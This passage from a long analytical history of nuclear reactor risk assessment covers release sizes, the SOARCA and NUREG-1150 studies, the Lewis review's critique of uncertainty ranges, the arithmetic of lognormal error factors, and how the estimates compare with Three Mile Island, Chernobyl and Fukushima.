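Even in the bottom row, the Salem peak remains very improbable, because the weather factor still applies. The NRC's staff was therefore right to tell the commissioners that the chance of the peak was very low, whatever its exact value. When Sandia and the NRC answered the newspapers, they addressed the peak, which was the easiest part of the calculation to defend. The average case deserves more concern. If SST1 releases were 100 times more frequent, Indian Point 2 would average two early deaths every three years, which an operator could not attribute to rare weather.

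### A release ten times smaller

The 1982 study's death estimates also depended on its source terms, the amounts of radioactive material assumed to escape. These came from the 1975 study, and many specialists already suspected that they were too large. Less material escapes when hot vapours stick to cooler pipes, particles clump together and fall, and some material dissolves in water. The calculations left out or underestimated several of these effects. Sandia National Laboratories told Palladino that real releases might be at least ten times smaller, and that a tenfold reduction would cut the mean number of early deaths a hundredfold or more.

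Strip reports the results for Indian Point as percentages of the full SST1 release. Applied to the averages for the standard reactor, they give:

| Size of release | Mean early deaths | Mean cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Full SST1 | 831 | 8,110 |
| One-half | about 250 | about 6,000 |
| One-tenth | about 8 | about 2,600 |
| One-twentieth | about 2 | about 1,500 |
| One-hundredth | about 0.2 | about 400 |

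The reductions apply to everything except the noble gases, such as xenon and krypton. The threshold for early death in this calculation was 320 rads. Cancer deaths fall more slowly than the release, probably because a smaller release contaminates less land badly enough for the authorities to close it, so more people stay and receive low doses.

A smaller release would lower Salem's peak even more directly. With a release one-tenth the size of SST1, Aldrich and colleagues found that early deaths stopped about five miles from the plant, even in the worst weather, so Wilmington, 18 miles away, would have none. Most of the 100,000 deaths, including the city's share, would presumably disappear. The figure thus depends on an assumption about how much cesium, iodine and tellurium can leave a damaged reactor within a few hours, which more weather records could not have tested.

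The NRC postponed its new siting rules until it had better source terms, which it expected in 1983. Its staff found the study somewhat reassuring and told the commissioners that the existing siting policy was not seriously flawed.

### The case for publishing the peaks

The staff began its briefing by summarising the public's complaints, including that the NRC misled people about the worst possible accident and that predictions of very low probabilities deserve little trust. On the second view, the estimated consequences are more reliable than the estimated probability, and citizens should see them before an official multiplies them by a doubtful probability and makes the risk look negligible.

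The Union of Concerned Scientists cites the congressional table in a critique of the industry's risk studies. One of its complaints is that the studies assume workers make far fewer mistakes than they have made in actual operation. If so, core melts are more frequent than the studies suggest, and every later number in the staff's chain is too low by the same factor. This is a good reason to doubt the one in 10,000 estimate for a core melt, but it doesn't affect the estimated chance of rain over Wilmington.

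Another argument for publishing is practical. Congress had to decide how much liability coverage to require, so it needed to know how severe a very large accident could be as well as how often one might occur. The NRC had accepted this itself. In December 1980 its chairman, John Ahearne, sent Senator Abraham Ribicoff a range of estimates while commenting on proposals to change the Price-Anderson Act. The estimates ran from 700 to 50,000 early deaths for accidents with a frequency of one in a billion reactor-years, and from none to 5,000 for those with a frequency of one in a million.

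The staff used that letter to argue that the Sandia results were not new. The letter had listed about 20 environmental statements and several risk studies with similar extremes. But it also shows how much the 1975 averages left out. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated fewer than one early death at a frequency of one in a million. A person living near Indian Point would have learned more from the range of zero to 5,000 early deaths, which drew on a study of that plant.

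A peak is nevertheless a poor statistic to publish alone. It tends to grow as analysts run more weather cases, even if the risk stays the same. As NIRS points out, the peaks may not be the worst possible results, because CRAC2 used only a year of weather and did not model how often rain fell more than 30 miles away. But a worse case would also be rarer. The peaks also have different probabilities, so ranking plants by them compares events of different rarity. The Allens Creek peak, for example, had about a quarter of the typical one-in-10,000 chance.

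A table with the mean, the 99th percentile and the peak, each with its frequency, would have answered both sides, and Sandia had most of what it needed to make one. The Sandia researchers left the peaks out of their report because they thought the figures were meaningless, so the public first saw the figures without probabilities. Bernero released the raw data two weeks later, warning that only analysts experienced with CRAC2 should use it.

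### SOARCA: the same question with slower accidents

The NRC re-estimated the consequences of severe accidents in its State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA). The main report, published in 2012, covers Peach Bottom and Surry, the two plants Rasmussen's team had studied. The 1982 table listed peaks of 72,000 early deaths for Peach Bottom and 31,000 for Surry.

The SOARCA team calculated releases by simulating particular accidents rather than starting from a prescribed release. It selected groups of accident sequences with an estimated core damage frequency of at least one per million reactor-years, or one per ten million if the release would bypass the containment. It then simulated the melting core and the containment with a code called MELCOR and passed the resulting releases to MACCS.

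Most of the selected accidents were station blackouts, in which a plant loses both grid power and its emergency diesel generators, typically after an earthquake. Batteries keep some cooling under control for several hours in the long-term version, but are also lost in the short-term version. For Surry, the team added a blackout in which hot gas ruptures a steam generator tube, and an accident in which the two one-way valves fail. The 1975 team had estimated the frequency of the valve accident at four in a million reactor-years. The NRC's newer estimate was about three in 100 million, below the cutoff, but the team kept the accident because earlier studies had found it so important.

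The team simulated each accident with and without the portable pumps, generators and procedures that plants adopted after the September 2001 attacks. Operators who used them either prevented core damage or delayed and reduced the release. Without them, the core melted and radioactive material escaped, but the calculated risk of early death was still essentially zero.

Several changes explain this result. In the simulations, the core took hours to melt through its vessel, even in the short-term blackout. SST1 assumed a severe breach of the containment, but Surry's concrete containment cracked and leaked as the pressure rose. Airborne material therefore had time to settle inside, and the release from Surry's short-term blackout began about a day after the power failed. Research since 1975 had also persuaded most specialists that a steam explosion was extremely unlikely to break the containment.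 The team also modelled each area's evacuation in detail, and in the model most people had left before a significant release.

The largest cesium release in these simulations was about 2 percent of the core's inventory, roughly a thirtieth of the amount in SST1. In Strip's results for Indian Point, reducing the SST1 release to one-twentieth lowers the average number of early deaths from 831 to about two, and reducing it to one-hundredth lowers the average to below one. SOARCA's finding is therefore consistent with the 1982 calculations for a smaller release. A later release reduces early deaths further by giving people more time to leave.

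Using the linear model, the team still estimated that an average person living within ten miles would have very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from a cancer caused by the accident. Most of that risk came from low doses received after people returned home. The report gives individual risk, not total deaths, which makes it awkward to compare with the 1982 table. Among 100,000 people, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean ten deaths, and deaths among people farther away would add to that number.

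The main objection to SOARCA is that it left out the rarer accidents, which are the most likely to kill people quickly. An accident with a frequency of one in five million reactor-years falls below the general cutoff, yet it could be far worse than anything the team simulated. Thirty such accidents would also have a combined frequency of six in a million reactor-years, which is above the cutoff. Farmer's limit line had the same weakness. The team reduced the problem by grouping similar sequences before applying the cutoff, but this still leaves the risk below the cutoff unmeasured.

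This objection does not justify SST1's original frequency of one in 100,000 reactor-years. That is ten times the cutoff, yet the team found no accident that frequent with a release that large and fast. Either such a release is physically much harder to produce than the NRC's staff believed in 1982, or it requires a rarer accident. The early-death estimate of essentially zero therefore applies only to the accidents in the study, and the total risk of early death from a reactor could be higher.

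SOARCA deliberately excluded accidents at several reactors on one site, accidents during shutdown, fires in spent fuel pools, sabotage, and earthquakes strong enough to damage the core and break the containment at the same time. The last exclusion is the most relevant to the Salem figure, because such an earthquake could cause an early release and also block roads.

In later studies, the NRC and Sandia varied many inputs at once for Peach Bottom and Surry, and added Sequoyah in Tennessee. Sequoyah has a smaller containment that relies on baskets of ice to condense steam, so burning hydrogen is more likely to break it early. The estimated risk of early death was essentially zero there too. SOARCA did not include Salem. Salem's containment is a large concrete building broadly similar to Surry's, and the same physical processes should reduce a release from it, but the plant's systems, earthquake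 risk and evacuation routes differ.

### A full assessment of one site

To find out how much the omitted accidents matter, analysts would have to estimate the effects of all of them on the public. In 2011 the NRC's commissioners told the staff to do this for one site, in the full-site Level 3 PRA project. The NRC had not done such an analysis on that scale since the early 1990s. The staff chose Vogtle in Georgia and used its two older reactors as the reference plant.

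The project covers accidents at full power and during shutdown, with causes ranging from pipe breaks to fires, earthquakes and high winds. It also covers the spent fuel pools and the dry casks that hold older fuel. NIRS had complained that the 1982 figures left out the pools, where a reactor accident might spread to a large stock of radioactive waste. The staff plan to finish with a combined estimate for the site, including accidents that involve more than one reactor or pool at once.

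The NRC has been publishing the results in draft volumes since 2022. The first covered accidents that begin inside the plant with a reactor at full power, and later ones covered fires, earthquakes and wind. The drafts describe the plant largely as it was in 2012, before it had all the portable equipment that the NRC required after the Fukushima accident, so the staff also estimates how much that equipment would reduce the risk.

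Vogtle is a poor stand-in for Salem when estimating deaths. So few people live near Vogtle that its peak of 200 early deaths is one of the lowest in the Greenpeace copy of the 1982 table. The project can estimate how often large, early releases might happen at such a plant and which accidents would cause them. To replace the 100,000-death figure, somebody would have to do the same work for Salem's own reactors and then model how the releases would affect Wilmington.

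## 1978 to 1990: what the uncertainty ranges mean and leave out

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that its figures for early deaths could be too high or too low by a factor of about four, and its probabilities by a factor of five. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable, partly because a panel of outside experts had found these uncertainty factors much too small.

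### The Lewis review

The NRC created the panel because Morris Udall, who chaired the House Interior Committee, had written to it with misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. In July 1977 it appointed seven experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California at Santa Barbara. They included past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had taken no part in the argument.

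Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged event trees and fault trees a sound method and recommended that the NRC use them more. They could not tell whether the study's core melt estimate was too high or too low. The study made some cautious assumptions and gave operators too little credit for improvising during an accident, but it also handled common-cause failures badly. They were sure that the stated uncertainty range, a factor of five, was too narrow, but had no time to work out a better one. Lewis repeated this view on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and said he thought Rasmussen agreed.

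The panel's most striking example concerned the control rods that shut down a boiling-water reactor. The 1975 team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion times, which the team took as its lower bound. For its upper bound it assumed that in 1 percent of the cases in which one rod fails, all three do, or once in a million times. It then took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, as it had for earthquakes:

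√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

An ordinary average of the same two bounds is about one in two million, 500 times higher than the team's figure of one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower bound absurd and saw no reason why the truth should lie midway between the two. They would have preferred to state a credible pair of bounds and carry both through the rest of the calculation. By using a single figure, the team left its ignorance about the rods out of the final range.

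The team had also applied its results for two reactors to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences among the reactors. The boiling-water reactor in the study had an automatic pump trip that made core melt ten times less likely if the control rods failed to shut the reactor down. Many other reactors lacked one in 1975.

On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary. It told its staff to send the Lewis review to everyone known to have received the study, and to stop distributing the study without it. The staff could still use the study to compare one design or accident sequence with another, but could not make its probabilities the main basis for a decision. This distinction makes sense because some errors cancel in a comparison. If every failure rate is three times too low, the total is wrong but the ranking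 of single failures is unchanged. The commission also said it supported wider use of the method.

The nuclear industry disputed whether the study's estimates were too high or too low more than it disputed the width of the range. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for American electricity companies, had published its own reviews of the study. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average result was most likely 12 times too high and at worst less than four times too low. It also concluded that the 90 percent range was too small by a factor of 13. A factor of five either way makes the top of the range 25 times the bottom. If the 13 applies to that ratio, the corrected range is about a factor of 18 either way. In 1981, Erdmann and colleagues proposed upper factors of 15 and 20, several times those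 in the study.

A 1981 paper in *Nuclear Technology*, *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, reports another EPRI conclusion, that the ranges were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly understated". This is hard to reconcile with the numbers above, because a correction by a factor of 13 seems large enough to count as a great understatement.

### What a 90 percent range describes

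A core melt frequency of one in 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty factor of five either way, could be as low as one in 100,000 or as high as one in 4,000. If this is a 90 percent range, the analyst is 90 percent confident that the true long-run frequency lies inside it, assuming the event trees, fault trees and data are sound.

Such a range covers the uncertainty in the death toll at one frequency on the exceedance curve, though people often misread it as a forecast of the next accident. On the 1975 curve, a frequency of one in 10 million per reactor-year corresponds to at least 110 early deaths, and the factor of four turns this into a range of about 28 to 440. But if a core melted tomorrow, the study's estimates give about a 149 in 150 chance that fewer than ten people would die early. The most likely result of the next accident is therefore below the range, and an unlucky accident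 could exceed it.

Where an accident falls along the curve depends on chance, while the band around the curve represents incomplete knowledge. Even if better data shrank the band to a line, one accident might still kill nobody and the next might kill a thousand people.

### The arithmetic of error factors

Analysts usually describe these ranges with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the uncertain quantity follows a bell curve. It suits estimates that may be several times too high or too low, and it never produces a negative frequency. Lewis and colleagues found that some of the 1975 data did not look lognormal at all, but they doubted that the choice distorted any input by more than a factor of two or three.

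Two numbers define the distribution. One is the median, m, which has an even chance of being too high or too low. The other is the error factor, EF, the 95th percentile divided by the median. The 90 percent range then runs from m / EF to m × EF. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm,

σ = ln(EF) / 1.645

mean = m × exp(σ² / 2).

For an error factor of 10, σ is 1.40 and the mean is exp(0.98), or about 2.7 times the median.

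| Error factor | σ | Mean divided by median | Chance that the true value is below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.6 | 69% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.7 | 76% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 5.3 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.80 | 50 | 92% |

The 1975 team published medians, and Lewis and colleagues report that some readers mistook them for means and so thought the estimated risk was lower than it was. A median of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years has a mean of about one in 12,000 if the error factor is 5, and about one in 3,800 if it is 20. Widening the range therefore more than triples the mean, even if no new way for a core to melt has been discovered.

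When analysts multiply independent quantities, the squares of the logarithms add:

(ln EF)² = (ln EF₁)² + (ln EF₂)² + …

Suppose a release frequency has an error factor of 5 and the number of deaths per release has an error factor of 4. The expected deaths per year then have an error factor of 8.4. This is less than 20, the product of the two factors, because an error that large would require both estimates to be badly wrong in the same direction.

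Lewis and colleagues found that experts put the dose that kills half the people exposed, given supportive treatment, at values from 400 to 600 rads. The lower value would double the 1975 estimate of early deaths and the higher one would halve it. If the total error factor is 4 and this disagreement accounts for a factor of 2, working the formula backwards gives a factor of only 3.3 for everything else combined. That leaves little room for uncertainty about the size of the release, because halving the release in the earlier example with 25,000 people near a plant cut early deaths from 985 to 54, a factor of 18.

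Uncertainty ranges also depend on whether the estimates behind them are independent. The illustrative plant with two diesel generators had a core damage frequency of 1.2 per million reactor-years if the diesels failed independently, each with probability 0.02. Suppose that 0.02 is the mean of a distribution with an error factor of 3, and that the analyst took both diesels' failure probability from the same records, so that any error in the records affects both estimates. The error factor for the failure of both is then 3 × 3 = 9, where the formula for independent quantities would give 4.7. The mean core damage frequency rises to about 1.9 per million, because the cases in which both diesels are worse than expected raise the mean more than the cases in which both are better lower it.

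Regulators usually compare means with their limits, partly because means can be added. If ten accident sequences each have a median frequency of one per million reactor-years and an error factor of 10, each has a mean of 2.7 per million, and the mean of the total is 27 per million. Adding the medians gives 10 per million, which is neither the mean nor the median of the total. Multiplying a mean frequency by an average number of deaths also gives the expected deaths per year, as long as the errors in the two are independent.

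For a given median, the mean also rises with uncertainty. Suppose one plant has a median of 10 core melts per million reactor-years and an error factor of 3, and another has a median of 5 and an error factor of 20. Their means are 12.5 and 26, so the second plant is twice as safe by the median but about twice as dangerous by the mean. Using the mean gives its owner a reason to find out more about the plant.

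The drawback of the mean is that it depends heavily on the highest values in the distribution, which have the least evidence to support them. With an error factor of 20, the highest 5 percent of the distribution contributes 57 percent of the mean. Two analysts who disagree only about the most pessimistic possibilities can therefore publish very different means.

### NUREG-1150

In its next large study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried to state the uncertainties properly. *Severe Accident Risks*, published in 1990 and usually called by its document number, NUREG-1150, covered Surry and Peach Bottom again, along with Sequoyah in Tennessee, Zion in Illinois and Grand Gulf in Mississippi. The NRC had conceded in 1979 that its peer review of the Reactor Safety Study was inadequate, and this time it commissioned an outside review of the draft.

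The analysts lacked adequate data on many questions about a melting core, so they asked experts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's example calculation for Surry includes experts' estimates of the pressure at which the containment would fail and the fraction of each group of fission products that would leave the core. Each expert gave a probability distribution instead of a single value, and the analysts averaged the distributions with equal weight. Suppose one expert is confident that a containment will fail at about 120 pounds per square inch and another is equally confident that it will fail at about 150. The average has a peak at each value, so the final range reflects their disagreement, but averaging cannot correct an error that all the experts share.

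The analysts then had to combine many uncertain inputs. The 1975 team had drawn values at random for its frequency calculations. NUREG-1150 used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws more evenly. For 200 runs, the computer divides each input's distribution into 200 slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values at random with those of the other inputs. Exactly ten of the 200 runs use a value from the top 5 percent of a given input, whereas ordinary random draws might produce six or fourteen. Each run gives a complete estimate of the risk, and the spread of the results gives the range.

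For accidents that began inside the plant, the 95th percentile of the core damage frequency was 10 to 100 times the 5th percentile, depending on the plant, so each end of the range was a factor of about three to ten from the middle. For Surry, Sandia National Labs' *Analysis of core damage frequency* gives a mean of about 40 per million reactor-years and a 90 percent range of about 7 to 130. The 1975 estimate for Surry was 60 per million, and the factor of five gives a range of 12 to 300.

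The newer range is proportionally no wider than the one Lewis and colleagues rejected, so they may have exaggerated the problem, at least for core damage. Analysts in 1990 also had 15 more years of operating experience, which should have narrowed the range. But both studies could have omitted the same things, in which case their agreement about the width proves little.

The central estimates fell at both plants that the NRC had studied before, and more at Peach Bottom than at Surry. Some of the drop reflected physical changes to the plants. Surry's owner, for example, had connected the high-pressure injection and auxiliary feedwater systems of its two reactors so that one could help the other. Better analysis also contributed. Simulations of Peach Bottom showed that if the reactor failed to shut down, it would produce less power than analysts had assumed, which would give operators more time.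 The NRC called such assessments "snapshots in time", and two of them may differ partly because the plant changed in between.

The most relevant result for early deaths is the frequency of large releases. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, early deaths begin when about 10 percent of the core's iodine escapes. At the five plants, releases above that level had a frequency of 1 to 5 per million reactor-years. In the 1975 study, the two worst release categories at Surry, each releasing 70 percent of the iodine, had a combined frequency of about 9 per million. The release amounts the 1975 team assumed for early containment failure were also close to the top of the new ranges. Smith, Johnson and colleagues, in *The NUREG-1150 probabilistic risk assessment for the Surry Nuclear Power Station*, describe the risk from accidents that start inside the plant as somewhat lower than the 1975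 estimate.

In the new study, accidents that bypass the containment, for example through a ruptured steam generator tube, could still release about as much radioactive material as the largest releases in the 1975 study. Uncertainty about the size of releases affected estimates of early deaths more than estimates of cancer deaths, because radiation causes early death only above a threshold dose.

### How far to trust an expert's range

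An expert is well calibrated if about 90 of every 100 of their 90 percent ranges contain the true value. Lewis and colleagues defended the use of expert opinion with an example from horse racing. The starting odds reflect the opinions of experienced handicappers and the betting public, and over many races they match the results closely.

The handicapping example is fair, but it applies to only some of the questions reactor analysts face. Handicappers see the result within minutes and can learn from thousands of races. An engineer estimating how often a common type of pump fails is in a similar position, but nobody has such experience of containments bursting or reactor vessels rupturing. Lewis and colleagues thought that relying on opinion could lead to really large errors only where there was no experience at all, and they gave vessel rupture as an example.

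Physicists have also given ranges that missed the true value. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in March 1954, the designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true age. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg chose both cases for *Probing the Improbable* (2008) because they were failures, so they do not show how often expert ranges fail.

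Poor calibration can have a large effect on an error factor. Suppose experts give 90 percent ranges that extend a factor of 5 either way, but those ranges contain the truth only 70 percent of the time. If the errors are lognormal, the correct factor is about 13. If the ranges contain the truth half the time, it is about 50. Replacing a factor of 5 with one of 20, as some of the 1981 proposals roughly did, implies that the original ranges would have contained the truth about 62 percent of the time. Core melts are too rare for anyone to check this directly.

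### Parameters, models and missing accidents

The bomb designers ignored a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the bomb's energy, and Kelvin did not know that radioactive decay heats the Earth. Both mistakes were omissions rather than small measurement errors, so a range around the numbers in their calculations would not have covered them.

Risk analysts distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about a number in the calculation, such as how often a diesel generator fails. The 1975 study and NUREG-1150 both included it. Model uncertainty is doubt about how the calculation represents the plant or the accident. The 1975 ranges mostly omitted it, and the case of the three control rods shows how one arbitrary choice could hide it. NUREG-1150 included much of it through expert judgments about containments and releases, but left other model choices out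 of its main ranges.

At Surry, the estimated frequency of core damage from earthquakes depended heavily on which estimates of how often strong shaking occurs the analysts used. The mean was 116 per million reactor-years with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's estimates and 25 with EPRI's. Fires added about 11, and accidents that begin inside the plant added 40, for a total of 167 with Livermore's estimates and 76 with EPRI's. The range of 7 to 130 includes neither fires nor earthquakes, so quoting it as the range for all core damage at Surry leaves out about half the total frequency with EPRI's estimates, or three-quarters with Livermore's.

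Completeness uncertainty is doubt about accidents missing from the calculation. No range includes it, since analysts cannot assign a distribution to an accident they have not thought of. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no event tree could be complete and asked whether the missing accidents might at least double the total risk, but they could not agree on an answer. Some members thought unknown accidents would increase the risk by anything from a small amount to a small multiple. Others had, in the report's words, a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a member from Princeton University, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could prove.

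By 1990 analysts had learned that the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps could fail when they lost their cooling, letting water leak out as it would from a small broken pipe. Including these seal failures raised the estimated frequency of small leaks at Surry tenfold. In the 1975 study, small pipe breaks accounted for 20 of Surry's estimated 60 core melts per million reactor-years. If nothing else had changed, ten times as many small leaks would have raised the total to 240, four times the published estimate. That is a significant omission by the panel's definition, although 240 is still inside the 1975 range of 12 to 300. The new connections between Surry's two reactors more than offset the effect of the additional leaks.

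The NRC warned readers of NUREG-1150 to treat any core damage frequency below 10 per million reactor-years with caution, partly because of events the study had not considered. Grand Gulf's median was about 1 per million, but its 95th percentile was above 10 per million.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this caution into a general argument about very small probabilities. They wrote about particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth, but the argument applies to any risk assessment. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of the disaster if the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

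P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report gives P(X | A). The second term of the formula covers the possibility that the report is wrong, and it can easily be the larger term when P(X | A) is very small.

Suppose a study puts the frequency of some catastrophe at one in a billion per year, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it overlooked a route by which the catastrophe happens once in 100,000 years. The possible omission adds

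0.001 × 0.00001 = 0.00000001,

or one in 100 million per year. The combined estimate is about one in 90 million, 11 times the study's figure. The same doubt hardly affects a larger estimate:

| Frequency in the study, per year | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | almost unchanged |
| 1 in a million | 1% higher |
| 1 in 100 million | about twice as high |
| 1 in a billion | 11 times as high |
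| 1 in a trillion | about 10,000 times as high |

In a harsher example, Ord and colleagues assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument was flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it was. Those assumptions raise an estimated risk of one in a billion to about one in a million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a risk assessment may, if anything, be optimistic. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Hospitals make dose errors in about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations, although lives depend on the arithmetic. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11 percent of the statistical results. These rates come from other fields and include many harmless errors, so they give only a rough idea of how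 often risk assessments are seriously flawed.

An accelerator study offers a closer parallel. Before Brookhaven's heavy-ion collider started up, physicists estimated that the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each of the roughly 30 steps in their argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far higher than the risk they estimated. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth's long survival, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate was lower, below one in a trillion per year.

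Ord and colleagues also distinguish between mistakes in the theory, the model and the calculation. A range for model and parameter uncertainty would not cover calculation mistakes such as a programming error or a mix-up of units like the one that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter spacecraft in 1999.

The law paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to courts judging dangerous experiments. It cites the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. A judge who accepted that the theory implied such a number would still need to know how likely the theory was to be wrong.

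### Replies to the argument

For moderate estimates, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that an error could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it can be too low by far more.

Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that holding on to the pencil might be just as dangerous, so the two possibilities cancel. They also accept that small probabilities can be trustworthy. The chance of winning a lottery can be far below one in a million, and that figure is reliable because the mechanism is simple and has been tested many times. They calculate that even if their own argument has a 90 percent chance of being wrong, the estimate in their example rises from one in a billion to about one in 10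 million.

A more troubling objection is that the added numbers are invented. The formula does not supply the 1 in 1,000 chance of an omission or the frequency of the omitted route, and a critic can make any activity look dangerous by picking large enough values. The usual answer is that leaving a number out amounts to setting it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. For reactors, there is also evidence from the Browns Ferry fire, which exposed a route that the 1975 team had dismissed, with an estimated frequency of one core melt in 100,000 reactor-years. An omitted route with that frequency is therefore realistic for core melt, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing one looks too low.

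It is less realistic for the 100,000 deaths at Salem, to which Sandia also gave a chance of one in a billion per year. Even if the analysis overlooked a way to melt the core, that many deaths would also require the rare weather that carries the plume to a city. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a route was omitted, that it causes a large release once in 100,000 years, and that one release in 10,000 meets that weather. The omission then adds only one in a trillion per year. To add one in 100 million, the mistake would have to be in the weather, evacuation or dose calculations, so that a much more common accident caused 100,000 deaths. Such a mistake is possible, but the weather records make it less plausible than another accident like Browns Ferry.

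Ord and colleagues apply their method to disasters so large that even a tiny added probability matters. For a catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people, adding one in 100 million to the yearly probability adds 0.001 expected deaths a year. That is ten times the contribution of the Salem peak but less than a sixth of the 0.0065 early deaths a year that Strip's averages imply for Indian Point 2.

Independent checks can reduce the chance of a flaw. If two separate arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million, provided they do not share a mistake. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator at CERN near Geneva, used several arguments in this way. Any tiny black holes would evaporate; a stable one would have to lose its electric charge to be dangerous, which it probably could not do; and old, dense stars would not exist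 if such objects could swallow them quickly. Two reactor studies that use the same failure data and similar event trees give much less protection, because one error can spoil both.

Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team look for danger while another makes the estimate, and having other people repeat the calculation. Where a model also predicts smaller, more common accidents, they suggest comparing the predicted number with the actual number.

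## 1979 to today: comparing the estimates with actual accidents

When Rasmussen's team finished its study, no American commercial reactor had suffered a core melt. Since then, accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima have wrecked five reactors. Analysts can now compare their lists of possible accidents with real ones and roughly check whether accidents are as rare as they calculated.

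### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure but then stuck open. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light depended only on the electrical signal telling the valve to close. Water escaped for more than two hours. The operators also read another instrument as a sign that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactive material got out.

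Risk analysis had pointed towards this kind of accident. A valve that sticks open drains a reactor much as a small broken pipe does, and small breaks caused more core melts than large ones in the 1975 calculations for Surry. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000) quotes Robert Bernero as saying in 1983 that practical uses of PRA "had anticipated a TMI-type event". Bernero thought the nuclear community had neglected these uses because it was preoccupied with safety goals.

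The event trees accounted less well for what operators might do. Analysts had asked whether the emergency pumps would start and keep running. At Three Mile Island the pumps did start, but operators who had misread the situation then cut back their flow. Rasmussen's team had also studied plants from two other manufacturers, and the relief valve in the Three Mile Island design opened more often during ordinary disturbances than in those plants.

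After the accident the NRC started a programme to look for high-risk accident sequences at particular plants. In 1988 it asked every owner to examine its own plant for weaknesses, and Lochbaum reports that all of them chose to use a PRA. In his 2014 talk *Beware of the Assumptions*, NRC Commissioner George Apostolakis said that the studies of Zion and Indian Point showed how much fires and earthquakes mattered, and that the main sources of risk differed even between sister reactors. Operators also began to train on full-scale simulators of their own control rooms, as Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) note in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*.

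### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, the operators of Chernobyl Unit 4, in Soviet Ukraine, were running an electrical test at low power. They had switched off the emergency cooling and pulled out more control rods than the rules allowed. In that state, steam bubbles in the cooling water raised the reactor's power. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, the graphite ends of the control rods entered the core first and briefly raised the power further. The surge blew apart the reactor, which had no Western-style containment building.

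The American and German risk studies had not examined this type of reactor, so the accident does not directly test their numbers. Since the 1950s, Western designers had avoided reactors like this one, in which a rise in power could speed up the chain reaction. Wheatley and colleagues recount that an accident at a small experimental reactor in Idaho had led to a rule that a rise in power must tend to slow the reaction.

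Chernobyl is better evidence about two assumptions that Lochbaum found in American PRAs, that plants obey their safety rules and that their design and construction are adequate. American owners were reporting more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems every year. Most of these were minor, and an analyst can include a known fault in a fault tree. But the operators at Chernobyl broke several rules for the same reason, to finish a test, which removed several protections at once. Few analysts who multiplied the probabilities of the separate violations would have found that combination likely.

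After the accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set a target for existing plants of no more than one severe core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, with large early releases at least ten times rarer. Analysts also paid more attention to reactors not running at full power. A French PRA showed that accidents at low power and during shutdown mattered, and the NRC studied them at two American plants in the early 1990s.

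### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The emergency diesel generators started, but within an hour a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. Over the following days the cores of three reactors melted.

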